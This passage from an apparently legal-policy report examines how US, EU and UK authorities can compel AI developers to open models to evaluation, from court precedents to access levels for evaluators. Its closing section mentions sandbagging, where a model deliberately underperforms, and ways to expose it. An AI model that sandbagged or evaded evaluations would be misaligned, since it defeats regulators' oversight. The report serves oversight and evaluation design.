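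In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Court applied the rule to workplace safety inspections, after the owner of a plumbing and electrical business in Idaho turned an inspector away. Congress had authorised these inspections without requiring warrants, which the Court held was unconstitutional. But the warrant it required is easy to get. The agency can show a judge that it chose the business under a general inspection plan based on neutral criteria, such as industry accident rates, and doesn't need evidence that the business has broken the law.

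Some businesses don't get even that protection. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police officers walked into a Brooklyn junkyard, asked for its licence and record of vehicles, and then found stolen cars. The Court allowed the inspection because junkyards are a "closely regulated" industry. It permits inspections of such businesses without a warrant only if the government has a substantial interest in regulating them, surprise inspections are necessary, and the statute limits inspectors' discretion enough to substitute for a warrant.

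*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) kept that exception narrow. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, and a hotelkeeper who refused could go to jail. By five votes to four, the Court struck the rule down because hotels had no chance to put their objections to a neutral decision-maker before being punished. The majority said the Court had treated only four industries as closely regulated: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. It worried that if hotels were added, almost any business would qualify.

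*Patel* is relevant because it involved records, which agencies routinely get by subpoena. The police wanted to read a guest register at the front desk, and the city lost because it demanded access on the spot. Traders would probably have relied on *Patel* to challenge the "special call" for source code, which also had no procedure for disputing the demand before complying.

### Which test would cover live use of a model?

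Suppose an agency orders a developer to give officials an account on an unreleased model so they can send it their own prompts for two weeks.

The agency would call this a subpoena, and *Donovan v. Lone Steer* (1984) is a good precedent for it. A Labor Department official served a subpoena for wage records in the lobby of a North Dakota motel. The motel argued that he needed a warrant, as in *Barlow's*. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the lobby was open to the public and the subpoena didn't authorise him to enter or inspect anything else. The developer is in the same position as the motel, because no official enters its private premises. It sets up the account itself, and if it refuses, the agency has to ask a judge to enforce the demand. Officials receive text that describes the product's behaviour, much as the salt reports described prices.

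The agency might not need any legal power to access a model that is already on sale. In *Maryland v. Macon* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a detective's purchase of two magazines in an adult bookshop was neither a search nor a seizure. The same reasoning should cover a chatbot subscription.

The developer would argue that compelled remote access is a search even without a physical visit, because officials would be operating private machines in a building closed to the public. *Arizona v. Hicks* (1987) supports this argument. Police who were lawfully in an apartment moved a stereo a few inches to read its serial number, and the Court held that moving it was a search, although looking at it wasn't. Prompting a model to find out what it can do is much more like moving the stereo than looking at it. *United States v. Jones* (2012) also helps the developer. The Court treated attaching a GPS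 tracker to a car as a search because the government had physically occupied private property to get information.

The developer's best argument may be that the demand is too vague, since an order for two weeks of open access names only the model. The FTC has a statutory duty to describe what it wants, which is hard to meet with exploratory testing, and under *See* the Constitution also requires specificity.

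If an agency required a developer's own staff to run a fixed list of prompts, a court would probably apply the subpoena test, and the agency would probably win. It is a closer call if officials explore an unreleased model themselves, though the search test seems slightly more natural. The difference is limited, however, because neither a subpoena nor a *Barlow's* warrant requires suspicion, and after *Patel* both routes mainly guarantee that a judge can review the demand before the developer has to comply.

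A judge can issue an inspection warrant only if Congress has given the agency a power to inspect, and many agencies that can subpoena records have no such power. If live use of a model counts as a search, those agencies can't compel it at all. Congress could fix this by making testing a condition of releasing a frontier model. Such a law would have fairly strong legal support, because the Court said in *See* that it wasn't questioning licensing programmes that require inspections before a company operates or markets a product.

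### Powers that Congress has actually granted

A demand that satisfies the Fourth Amendment can still fail in court if it doesn't follow the agency's own statute. In August 2015 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, sent a civil investigative demand to the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS). ACICS accredited for-profit colleges, whose students often borrow heavily. Among other things, the CFPB wanted a list of the schools ACICS had accredited since 2010.

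By law, a CFPB demand must state the nature of the conduct under investigation and the legal provision that applies. In *CFPB v. ACICS* (2017), the D.C. Circuit refused to enforce a demand that described its purpose as investigating "unlawful acts and practices in connection with accrediting for-profit colleges" and cited the agency's general powers. Courts judge whether a request is relevant by comparing it with the stated purpose, and this one didn't identify any conduct that might be unlawful or explain what accreditation had to do with consumer finance. The court didn't decide whether the CFPB could ever investigate accreditation. In 2018 another appeals court refused to enforce a similarly worded CFPB demand to a company that ran a database of public records.

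This is close to the European cement ruling, where the Commission lost because its reasons were too general. A US agency can easily fix the defect by writing a better statement and trying again. US courts also accept fairly general descriptions, as the D.C. Circuit did in 1992 in an FTC investigation of companies that promoted inventions.

The FTC's civil investigative demands must contain the same kind of statement, so *ACICS* is relevant to the demands to OpenAI and Anthropic that *Scoop* reported in October (Curi, 2026). A demand about "unlawful practices in connection with AI models" would be vulnerable to challenge. One about whether a developer misled customers by saying its model refuses to help with hacking should survive, and it would also help a judge tell which tests were relevant.

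A harder issue is whether a statute about documents and reports can be read to cover experiments. The agency would rely most on *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986). Dow had refused to let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspect a large chemical plant in Michigan for a second time, so the EPA hired a photographer to take pictures of it from an aeroplane. No statute mentioned aerial photography. The Supreme Court said that Congress doesn't have to list every technique, and that investigative authority generally includes the methods "traditionally employed or useful" for exercising it.

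*Dow* is good authority for letting officials test a public chatbot in inventive ways, but rather poor authority for making a developer hand over an unreleased model. The EPA photographed Dow's plant without requiring the company to do anything, whereas an order to open up a model would demand a good deal of the developer. When Congress compels companies to act, it usually specifies what they must do. An agency also can't expect judges to defer to its reading of an unclear statute, because the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright* (2024).

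### Compelled speech

The First Amendment restricts laws that compel speech as well as laws that silence it, and companies increasingly use it to challenge reporting duties. The outcome often depends on how strictly judges review the law. Under *strict scrutiny*, the government must show that the law is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest, and it usually loses. Under *intermediate scrutiny*, the usual test for commercial speech, the government must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. Some requirements to disclose purely factual information face an even more lenient test.

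X challenged a 2022 California law, AB 587, that required large social media companies to report twice a year to the attorney general on how they defined and dealt with hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar categories. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that these reports probably violated the First Amendment. The court applied strict scrutiny because the reports made companies take positions on contested political questions, which goes beyond describing a product.

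The case ended in a settlement in February 2025. According to California Insider's *California and X Corp. Reach Settlement in First Amendment Dispute*, the settlement declares that the disputed provisions violate the First Amendment, both in general and as applied to X. Some of the law survives, but a post on Eric Goldman's blog, *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law* (2025), describes the remainder as "a smoldering wreck" that the state is unlikely to want to enforce.

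A year later the same court upheld a different reporting law in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). Oregon requires drug manufacturers to explain large price increases to a state agency, which publishes most of what it receives. The court distinguished reports to an agency from laws that make a company address the public directly, such as a rule requiring health warnings on advertisements. It noted that two other appeals courts, in cases about tax forms for large cash payments and investment managers' reports to the securities regulator, had refused to treat reports to an agency as compelled speech merely because they were compulsory. The Ninth Circuit saw compelling reasons to agree, then upheld Oregon's law as a regulation of commercial speech that passed intermediate scrutiny.

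Judge Bea dissented from that part of the ruling because he thought that making a company explain its pricing strategy compelled non-commercial speech. The majority had to acknowledge an awkward precedent from 2024. In that case, the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a law that would have made online businesses report on how their services might harm children, even though the reports would have stayed confidential. Sending a report to an agency in private therefore helps the government's case but doesn't guarantee that it will win.

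The Supreme Court may now take up the Oregon case, which has become *PhRMA v. O'Day*. On 22 June 2026 it asked the federal government for its views, and Morgan (2026), a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, estimates that the Court hears roughly 70–75% of the cases in which it does this. One of the questions, as listed on SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* (2026), is whether intermediate scrutiny is the right test for laws like Oregon's. The AI developer xAI supports the drug manufacturers in its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026).

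xAI has its own case against California. Under AB 2013, in force since January 2026, developers of generative AI must publish a high-level summary of their training data that covers 12 topics, including where the data came from and whether it contains personal information. xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and published a brief summary the next day. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). He classed the summaries as likely commercial speech, because they help people to choose between AI products, and applied intermediate scrutiny. xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning its speech claim, which isn't enough for an injunction.

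xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard argument on 18 November. One of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported that the court had published no decision by 28 November and that the law remained in effect. The newest ruling on business disclosures is mixed. On 9 November the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked reports on indirect emissions and on climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

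A compulsory evaluation should be one of the easier kinds of compelled disclosure to defend, particularly once the product is on the market. A score on a hacking exercise is a fact about a product, and a developer that reports it to an agency isn't endorsing any view. An unreleased model is a little harder to fit under commercial speech, since there is no transaction for the information to assist. An order to explain in writing whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, or which of its model's answers count as harmful, looks much more like the reports at issue when California lost.

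If officials type the prompts themselves, the developer says nothing. It could argue that the model's answers count as the developer's speech, but everyone involved would know that an official asked the question and that the developer hadn't endorsed the reply. The compelled-speech objection is therefore stronger against self-assessment than against evaluation run by the regulator.

### Retaliation, and when a company can sue

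An otherwise valid demand can be unlawful if the agency sent it to punish the recipient for speaking. In 2025 the FTC sent a civil investigative demand to Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors the press and had published an article about advertisements appearing beside extremist posts on X. According to the D.C. Circuit (2025), the demand covered every analysis the group had done of social media advertising and "all data sets and code" needed to replicate the work.

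In August 2025 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the FTC's demand to Media Matters, finding that the group would probably prove "retaliatory animus", according to MediaPost's *FTC Media Matters Probe Likely Violates 1st Amendment, Judge Says*. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group, says federal courts almost never stop an agency before it has tried to enforce a demand. In October the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend Sooknanan's order.

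The FTC settled in May 2026, before the appeals court decided the case. Media Matters (2026), which calls the settlement a total victory, reports that the agency withdrew the demand and promised never to send a substantially similar one. The district court's preliminary finding and the appeals court's refusal to suspend it are useful to the next recipient of such a demand, but neither is a binding decision on the merits.

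AI developers often comment on politics and regulation, so some could plausibly argue that an agency's demand was retaliation for their speech. They would need evidence of the agency's motive. A demand that followed a publicised accident would be much harder to portray as retaliation than one that followed a chief executive's criticism of the president.

Courts also used to make many recipients wait to challenge a subpoena, on the theory that it does no harm until a judge orders compliance. In *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*, New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed a faith-based network of pregnancy centres for information including its donors' identities. On 29 April 2026 the Supreme Court held unanimously that the subpoena had already injured the group's freedom of association, so it could go to federal court without waiting for a state judge to order compliance,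 according to Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Reinforces Donor Privacy Protections Permitting Immediate Federal Court Challenge* (2026).

The law firm King & Spalding expects the ruling to help recipients of civil investigative demands too. Its *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) calls it "a new and potentially powerful tool", especially where a demand burdens speech or association. A developer whose real complaint is cost or lost engineering time, though, hasn't suffered the kind of injury that the Court recognised. The Supreme Court's *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026) also didn't hold that the subpoena was unlawful. It sent the case back to a lower court, which still has to address that question.

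### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Until *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), it was unclear whether this protection covered information. Pesticide makers had to give the EPA health and safety data to register their products. The EPA could use one company's data when considering a rival's application, and could publish some of it. Monsanto said this destroyed the value of its research.

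The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. A trade secret is valuable because its owner can keep others from having it, and disclosure permanently ends that. But Monsanto won only in part, because the Court looked at what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted each batch of data. Between 1972 and 1978, the statute promised confidentiality for data marked as trade secrets, so breaking that promise could be a taking. There was no such promise before 1972, and after 1978 Monsanto knew the new terms and chose to submit data anyway in exchange for the right to sell pesticides. Even for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, Monsanto could only claim money afterwards and couldn't stop the EPA from acting.

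Tobacco companies won in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). A Massachusetts law required them to list each cigarette brand's ingredients in order of quantity, and let the state publish the lists if that might improve public health. The federal appeals court in Boston struck the law down, although the judges in the majority gave different reasons. The state offered the companies little in return beyond permission to keep selling a legal product. The companies already gave federal health officials a combined list of ingredients in confidence, and they objected to publication.

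In both cases, the constitutional harm came from the secret getting out, not from officials receiving it. If an agency keeps what it learns confidential, which the OCC breach shows is not guaranteed, the company still has its secret and its takings claim is weak. Oregon's drug law is an example. By the end of 2023, manufacturers had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets in their reports, according to the industry association, and the state had never published one. The Ninth Circuit rejected the association's takings claim. Judge Bea agreed with his colleagues on this point, noting that Oregon's trade secret laws had long contained a public-interest exception, so no company could expect absolute protection.

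xAI's takings claim has so far failed for a more basic reason. Judge Bernal accepted that a dataset might in theory be a trade secret, but found that the company had described hypothetical secrets in general terms without identifying its own. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, wrote before the ruling that a high-level summary was unlikely to reveal anything so specific. He also thought it plausible that a more controlled form of disclosure, such as to regulators, could serve some of the public interest. That concession to xAI's side of the argument is helpful to a regulator that wants to run evaluations in private.

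The expectations test also gives governments a reason to act early. A developer that trains a model after Congress has announced compulsory testing can hardly argue that the testing upset its expectations. But the Supreme Court may narrow this reasoning in *PhRMA v. O'Day*, where the second question is whether companies in highly regulated industries automatically lose any reasonable expectation that their trade secrets are safe.

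### Using the company's property

Live access raises a property argument that has little to do with secrecy. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a California rule letting union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, was automatically a taking because it appropriated the owners' right to keep people out. A developer could make the same argument against an order reserving its machines for officials for weeks at a time.

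The Court anticipated this and made an exception for inspections. It said that government health and safety inspections will generally not be takings, particularly when the government requires access as a condition of a licence or permit that it can legitimately withhold. Whether testing a frontier model would qualify might depend on how dangerous the judges think the product is. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government relied on *Monsanto* to defend a scheme that took part of farmers' raisin crops. Chief Justice Roberts answered that "raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack". He did not object to requiring safety information from sellers of hazardous substances, and a developer whose own reports discuss catastrophic misuse would have trouble arguing that its model is harmless.

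An agency might need more than access. Evaluators often want a version of the model without its usual refusals, and if the developer doesn't have one, someone would have to make it. The nearest American precedent is the dispute over an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the 2015 San Bernardino shooting. In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable some of the phone's protections so that the FBI could guess the passcode. The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders to support their other powers.

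Apple argued that no statute authorised such an order, that it imposed an unreasonable burden, and that forcing engineers to write code violated the First Amendment because code is speech. A magistrate judge in New York accepted Apple's reading of the All Writs Act in a separate case about another iPhone. In March the FBI announced that it had found another way into the San Bernardino phone and dropped the matter, so no appeals court ruled on these arguments.

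Apple's objections would apply only in part to an AI developer. The FBI wanted evidence about a customer, and Apple had done nothing to prompt an investigation, whereas a developer would be answering questions about its own product. Developers also supply such versions to CAISI already, which makes it hard to call the work unreasonable, but they do so by agreement. An agency that tried to compel developers to supply them would be asking a court to decide a question left open when the FBI dropped its request, and it would have a much better chance with a statute that explicitly authorized the demand.

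## What happens when a firm refuses or is based abroad?

A company can still refuse to hand anything over after losing every legal argument against a demand. The European Commission can then impose a fine itself, and the company has to sue to have it annulled. In the US, the FTC has to ask a federal judge to order compliance, so a company that ignores a civil investigative demand pays nothing until a judge has ruled.

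### Fines and court orders

Under Regulation 1/2003, as under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its yearly turnover and add up to 5% of its daily turnover for each day of delay. These penalties cover misleading answers, incomplete replies to binding demands and obstruction of inspections. A company with a yearly turnover of €20 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €200 million, plus up to about €2.7 million for each day of delay.

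Facebook paid such a fine under the EU's merger rules, which have the same 1% cap. When it sought approval to buy WhatsApp in 2014, it told the Commission that it couldn't reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically. Two years later WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers to their Facebook profiles, and the Commission found that Facebook's staff had known in 2014 that matching was possible. The Commission announced the fine in *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017). The fine covered two infringements because Facebook had given the false information in its notification form and again in reply to an information request, according to BetaNews' *Facebook hit with massive fine for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017).

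The penalty was far larger than earlier ones of its kind (Cleary Gottlieb, 2017), and would have been higher if Facebook hadn't cooperated, according to SCL's *Facebook Fined by EU Commission*. But it was less than 1% of the $19 billion price that Facebook had announced for WhatsApp, and the approval of the merger stood. Facebook had misstated what its software could do, and a regulator would fear the same from an AI developer. The Commission caught the misstatement because Facebook later used the ability in public, but a developer that understated its model's hacking skills might never reveal them that way.

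Firms have also been fined for interfering with evidence. The Commission fined the German energy company E.ON €38 million in 2008 after inspectors found that a seal they had left on a room overnight was broken. In 2024 it fined International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million because a senior employee had, during an inspection, deleted WhatsApp messages to a competitor.

The FTC's route is slower. A company can first ask the agency to narrow or withdraw a demand. If that fails and the company still refuses, the FTC sues, and once a judge has ordered compliance, further refusal is contempt of court. For special reports under section 6(b), the statute also sets a penalty of $100 a day, now several hundred dollars after inflation adjustments, which would do little to deter a large developer. Contempt penalties can be much larger. In 2019 the D.C. Circuit upheld penalties of $50,000 a day against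 three Chinese banks that refused to hand over records in an investigation into the evasion of sanctions on North Korea.

Fines work better against a company that withholds documents than against one that runs a test poorly. An authority can often prove that a file exists and that the company kept it back. To fine a developer for a half-hearted evaluation, officials would have to show that the model could have performed better, which is what they wanted the evaluation to find out.

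### Records kept in another country

Frontier developers may keep their models and records in a different country from the regulator. In 2022, while investigating a suspected cartel among carmakers over the recycling of old vehicles, the UK's CMA demanded documents from the BMW and Volkswagen groups, including their German parent companies. BMW's British subsidiary supplied what it had but said it couldn't demand documents held by its parent. The CMA fined the parent £30,000 plus £15,000 a day, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2023).

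BMW and Volkswagen won at first, when the lower court decided in February 2023 that the CMA could demand documents only from companies with a connection to the UK, and only documents that those companies held or legally controlled. The Court of Appeal reversed this in January 2024. According to Macfarlanes, it held that the power applies to any person, including foreign companies, because a narrower reading would leave a "gaping lacuna". Menon (2024) reported in *UK watchdog's information request to BMW in Germany was lawful* that the judges also worried about giving conspirators a "perverse incentive" to organise their cartels offshore.

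The ruling settled how far the power reaches, but the penalty was small. At £15,000 a day, refusing for a year would have cost BMW about £5.5 million. Parliament has since let the CMA impose penalties on the EU's scale. The CMA could expect BMW to pay, because BMW sells cars in Britain and wants to keep doing so. In April 2025, BMW and Volkswagen were among the carmakers that admitted taking part in the cartel and settled for fines totalling about £78 million.

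The EU's equivalent dispute involves Nuctech, the Chinese scanner maker. The Foreign Subsidies Regulation lets the Commission investigate whether money from non-EU governments gives a company an unfair advantage in Europe. In April 2024 officials raided Nuctech's Polish and Dutch subsidiaries and asked for certain Chinese employees' mailboxes, which were on servers a parent company ran in China, according to A&O Shearman. Obstruction carries the same penalties under this regulation as in competition cases.

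Nuctech asked the General Court to suspend the inspection decision, arguing that international law barred the Commission from compelling the production of documents stored outside the EU, that the subsidiaries couldn't access the mailboxes, and that Chinese law made disclosure a crime, according to Skadden's *EU Court Upholds Commission's Power To Demand Data Held by Foreign Companies* (2024). The court's president refused in August 2024. He didn't accept that the subsidiaries lacked access to the servers, or that a possible conflict with Chinese law justified a suspension, according to JD Supra's *EU Foreign Subsidy Regulation*. Nuctech lost again at the Court of Justice in March 2025 because it hadn't shown that the matter was urgent, according to MLex (2025).

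These were rulings on interim relief, and the main case is still open as far as the public record shows. At a hearing in April 2026, Nuctech said it had handed over data "under duress". According to Crofts (2026), in *EU court questions Nuctech's 'accessibility' of Chinese information in FSR raid*, the judges asked whether how the company had organised its IT system might undermine the EU's powers. If a company must open any system that its European staff can reach, an American AI developer whose London or Dublin engineers can prompt an unreleased model would struggle to argue that the model is out of reach. It could cut those engineers off, and the court may decide whether that works.

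A month after the hearing, China's Ministry of Justice forbade any organisation or individual to help carry out the EU's cross-border demands in the Nuctech case. Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China's Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules* (2026) argues that Nuctech can now say its own government has prohibited it from complying, but that this is unlikely to persuade the EU's courts. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *Aérospatiale* (1987), holding that a French law against disclosure didn't stop American judges from ordering a French manufacturer to produce evidence, though they should weigh the foreign government's interests.

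Geopolitechs also describes how the Commission handles subsidy cases when it can't get the evidence. When Chinese banks refused to hand over loan files in an investigation of coated paper around 2010, the Commission used much higher interest rates from elsewhere to calculate what the loans should have cost. The companies sued and lost. A legislature could apply the same rule to AI by letting a regulator presume that a model has a dangerous ability until the developer allows a test. The developer would then have a reason to cooperate and to make the test a good one. This would need a new law, because the Commission has to prove the infringement in a competition case.

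### 4chan and Kiwi Farms

Fines work on companies that have something to lose in the country that imposes them. 4chan, an American message board, says it has no staff, equipment or operations outside the US. But it told advertisers that about 7% of its more than 20 million monthly visitors were British, and Ofcom relied on this to apply the Online Safety Act. In April 2025 Ofcom sent it an information notice asking for the written risk assessment the act requires. 4chan didn't supply it, and that August Ofcom threatened a fine of £20,000 plus £100 a day for up to 60 days, according to Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026).

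4chan and the company behind Kiwi Farms, a discussion forum, sued Ofcom in Washington that summer. Ofcom still fined 4chan a total of £520,000 in 2026 over its age checks, risk assessment and terms of service (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). On 15 September Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the lawsuit. He found that Ofcom is sufficiently part of the British state to be immune from suit in American courts, and that the sites were using those courts "as a sword" against Ofcom rather than to defend themselves.

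Judge Contreras observed that Ofcom would probably have to come to the US to enforce a judgment against companies with nothing abroad, and that the sites could then still ask American courts for protection. American courts also have a long-standing rule against enforcing other countries' penalties. In *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, 4chan's lawyer, Byrne (2026), reads the judge's remarks as a warning that Ofcom would get "a very chilly reception", though the judge expressly took no view on whether Ofcom had violated anyone's rights. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, acknowledged the practical difficulty in October, telling a parliamentary committee that if foreign courts stood in the way, Ofcom would at some point have to accept that it couldn't recover the money.

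By then, companies had paid two of the eleven fines Ofcom had issued under the act since March 2025. Four of the sites that hadn't paid had blocked British visitors and three were running unchanged, according to reports collected in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026). Two bills in Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would remove the immunity that protected Ofcom. Both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its new term begins in January 2027.

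Meta, X and TikTok, which have British businesses, also objected to Ofcom's demands for content moderation data, but they challenged them in the UK courts. They lost in autumn 2026 because they hadn't shown that the demands were disproportionately burdensome, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*. The leading AI developers sell subscriptions and employ people in Britain, so their position is much closer to Meta's than to 4chan's.

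### X and the French investigation

X refused a French demand even though it has offices, users and advertisers in France. In July 2025 Paris prosecutors were investigating whether X had manipulated its recommender, and asked for access to the algorithm and to real-time data about posts. X said it had a legal right to refuse and called the investigation "politically motivated". It complained about the experts chosen to examine the algorithm, including the mathematician David Chavalarias, according to NDTV's *Musk's X Calls French Foreign Interference Probe "Politically Motivated", Refuses To Cooperate*. It also said it was "in the dark" about the specific allegations, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Says it Will Resist 'Politically Motivated' French Probe* (2025).

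Prosecutors searched X's French offices in February 2026 and summoned Elon Musk, its owner, for questioning on 20 April. The US Justice Department refused in a letter to help them, arguing that France was using criminal law to regulate "a public square" contrary to the First Amendment, according to Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal. Musk didn't appear. French police had arrested Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, when he flew into Paris in 2024, but Durov is a French citizen. According to Lawfare, there was no real chance of the same happening to Musk, an American backed by his government.

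On 7 May investigating judges took over the case. Prosecutors asked them to place Musk, the former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, which the judges can do by warrant if the suspects stay away (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026). In late August Johanna Brousse, who runs the Paris prosecutors' cybercrime section, was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, in a forthcoming book (Noude, *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*, 2026). There is no public sign that X has given investigators the algorithm.

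X has cooperated more with the European Commission than with French investigators, who got very little by threatening its executives with prosecution. X fights the Commission in court, but it also submitted a compliance plan that the Commission approved. This may be partly because the Commission can fine X up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaching the Digital Services Act, while the French case mainly threatens individuals who can avoid travelling to France.

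### Pressure from Washington

The US government has also pushed back against European fines. On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million, about $1 billion, under the Digital Markets Act after finding that it favoured its own services in search results and restricted app developers from directing users to offers elsewhere (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin warns EU's $1B fine against Google threatens US-European trade relationship*). The next day President Trump said the EU would pay a "very big price". He said the US would open an investigation under Section 301, a trade law that allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices (Ingham, 2026, *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine*). The US trade representative said the fine undermined "constructive dialogue" (Geo News, 2026, *Trump says EU to pay 'very big price' for Google fine*). It isn't clear whether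 new tariffs followed.

The US had made a similar threat in December 2025, when the trade representative's office responded to the Commission's fine on X by listing European companies that might face restrictions in the US, including the AI developer Mistral. The State Department also barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the country.

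Tariffs fall on European carmakers and farmers who have nothing to do with the case, and their governments can then put pressure on the Commission. Even so, the December threats didn't stop the Commission from fining Google seven months later. The threats may have influenced the size or timing of the fine, or led officials to drop other cases, but outsiders can't easily tell, because the Commission doesn't announce the cases it decides not to bring.

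Google was fined for its conduct, and a request for information or a test would attract less attention. But an evaluation might cause a different problem, because the US government could object on national security grounds to foreign officials testing an American model's hacking abilities. The White House wants a say in who gets access to frontier models, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. If Washington issued an order like China's, an American developer would be in much the same position as Nuctech.

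### Staying out of the market

If a company won't pay and has no local assets to seize, the authority can still try to shut it out of the market. Italy's data protection authority did this in January 2025 to DeepSeek, a Chinese frontier developer. It asked DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so Italians could still download and run them.

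OpenAI responded differently when the same authority sent it a similar order in March 2023. It blocked ChatGPT in Italy, changed its privacy notices and age checks, and restored the service within about a month. Italy was a small part of its market, but OpenAI could expect other European authorities to follow. The EU as a whole, with about 450 million people, has much more leverage than Italy or the UK alone. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses an evaluation and restrict its access to the EU market.

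Developers can also hold back one product while continuing to sell the rest. Apple kept its AI features off iPhones in the EU until spring 2025, about six months after their American launch, and blamed the Digital Markets Act. Meta's licence for the Llama 3.2 models, released in September 2024, barred people and companies based in the EU from using the versions that could process images. A developer that delays a model for half a year loses some sales to rivals, but it may accept that loss to keep officials away from a model it regards as commercially or politically sensitive. If it left Europe altogether, it would lose its existing European customers and give multinational companies a reason to choose a supplier whose models they can use in every office.

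The threat of exclusion is therefore fairly strong against a developer that wants to sell a particular model in Europe, but weak against one that is content to wait. It can work without any formal sanction. Anthropic agreed in June 2026 to share Mythos with the EU after months of talks, before the Commission's enforcement powers had taken effect.

Exclusion also works better for some purposes than others. If the Commission thinks that a shopping assistant is steering customers towards its owner's products, keeping the assistant out of Europe solves Europe's problem. But if it thinks that a model can break into company networks, exclusion does little to help, because a criminal who gets hold of the model elsewhere can still attack a hospital in Lyon. The Commission would also lose its best means of persuading the developer to let officials test the model.

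## What access does a meaningful evaluation need?

A developer can comply with a regulator's demand for access and still provide very little. It could give officials an ordinary customer account for an afternoon and truthfully say that it had let them test the model. If the model broke into a practice network, that one success would prove it can, but a failure would show only that it failed with the prompts, tools and time the officials had. A regulator deciding whether a model is safe mostly has to interpret failures, and deeper access helps mainly with that.

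### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels (AL) for outside evaluators. Each combines access to the model, information about it and time to work on it. The paper interprets the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

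| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | What evaluators can find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with safeguards removed or switched off | The model's standing instructions; dangerous topics in its training data; brief statements about the developer's own tests | At least 20 working days | Obvious weaknesses, and abilities that prompting brings out |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning and the probabilities behind each word | Also how the developer ran its tests, and the settings it uses | At least 20 working days | Abilities that extra training brings out; weak points in safeguards |
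| AL3 | White-box | Full internal test reports; a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 working days | Hidden behaviour that prompting misses |

Even AL1 would give evaluators much more access than a customer account does. They would get a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. They could switch off the separate filters that screen prompts and answers, and read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering. That reasoning can help show whether the model couldn't do a task or declined to do it.

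AL2 adds *grey-box access*, a limited view of the model's internals. Its most useful part may be *fine-tuning*, a short extra round of training on data the evaluators choose. A model that does badly on a hacking exercise may do much better after practising on similar ones, so fine-tuning gives a better estimate of the most it can do. Evaluators would also see the probability of each word the model might have written, which would let them estimate its success rate from fewer attempts.

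At AL3, evaluators could observe and alter the model's activations as it runs. Research on models with published weights suggests that this can expose behaviour that prompting misses, including *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately underperforms. When Charnock and colleagues wrote, nobody had shown this for closed models because no outside evaluator had tried these methods on one.

The 20 working days come from the EU code, and developers had been giving evaluators much less time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time evaluators mostly reuse existing tests and can't repair the ones that fail. Charnock and colleagues thought developers could already offer AL2 safely, but they based the access levels on published research, expert discussions and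 their reading of the code, and didn't measure how useful each kind of access is.

### What access, queries and computing power each add

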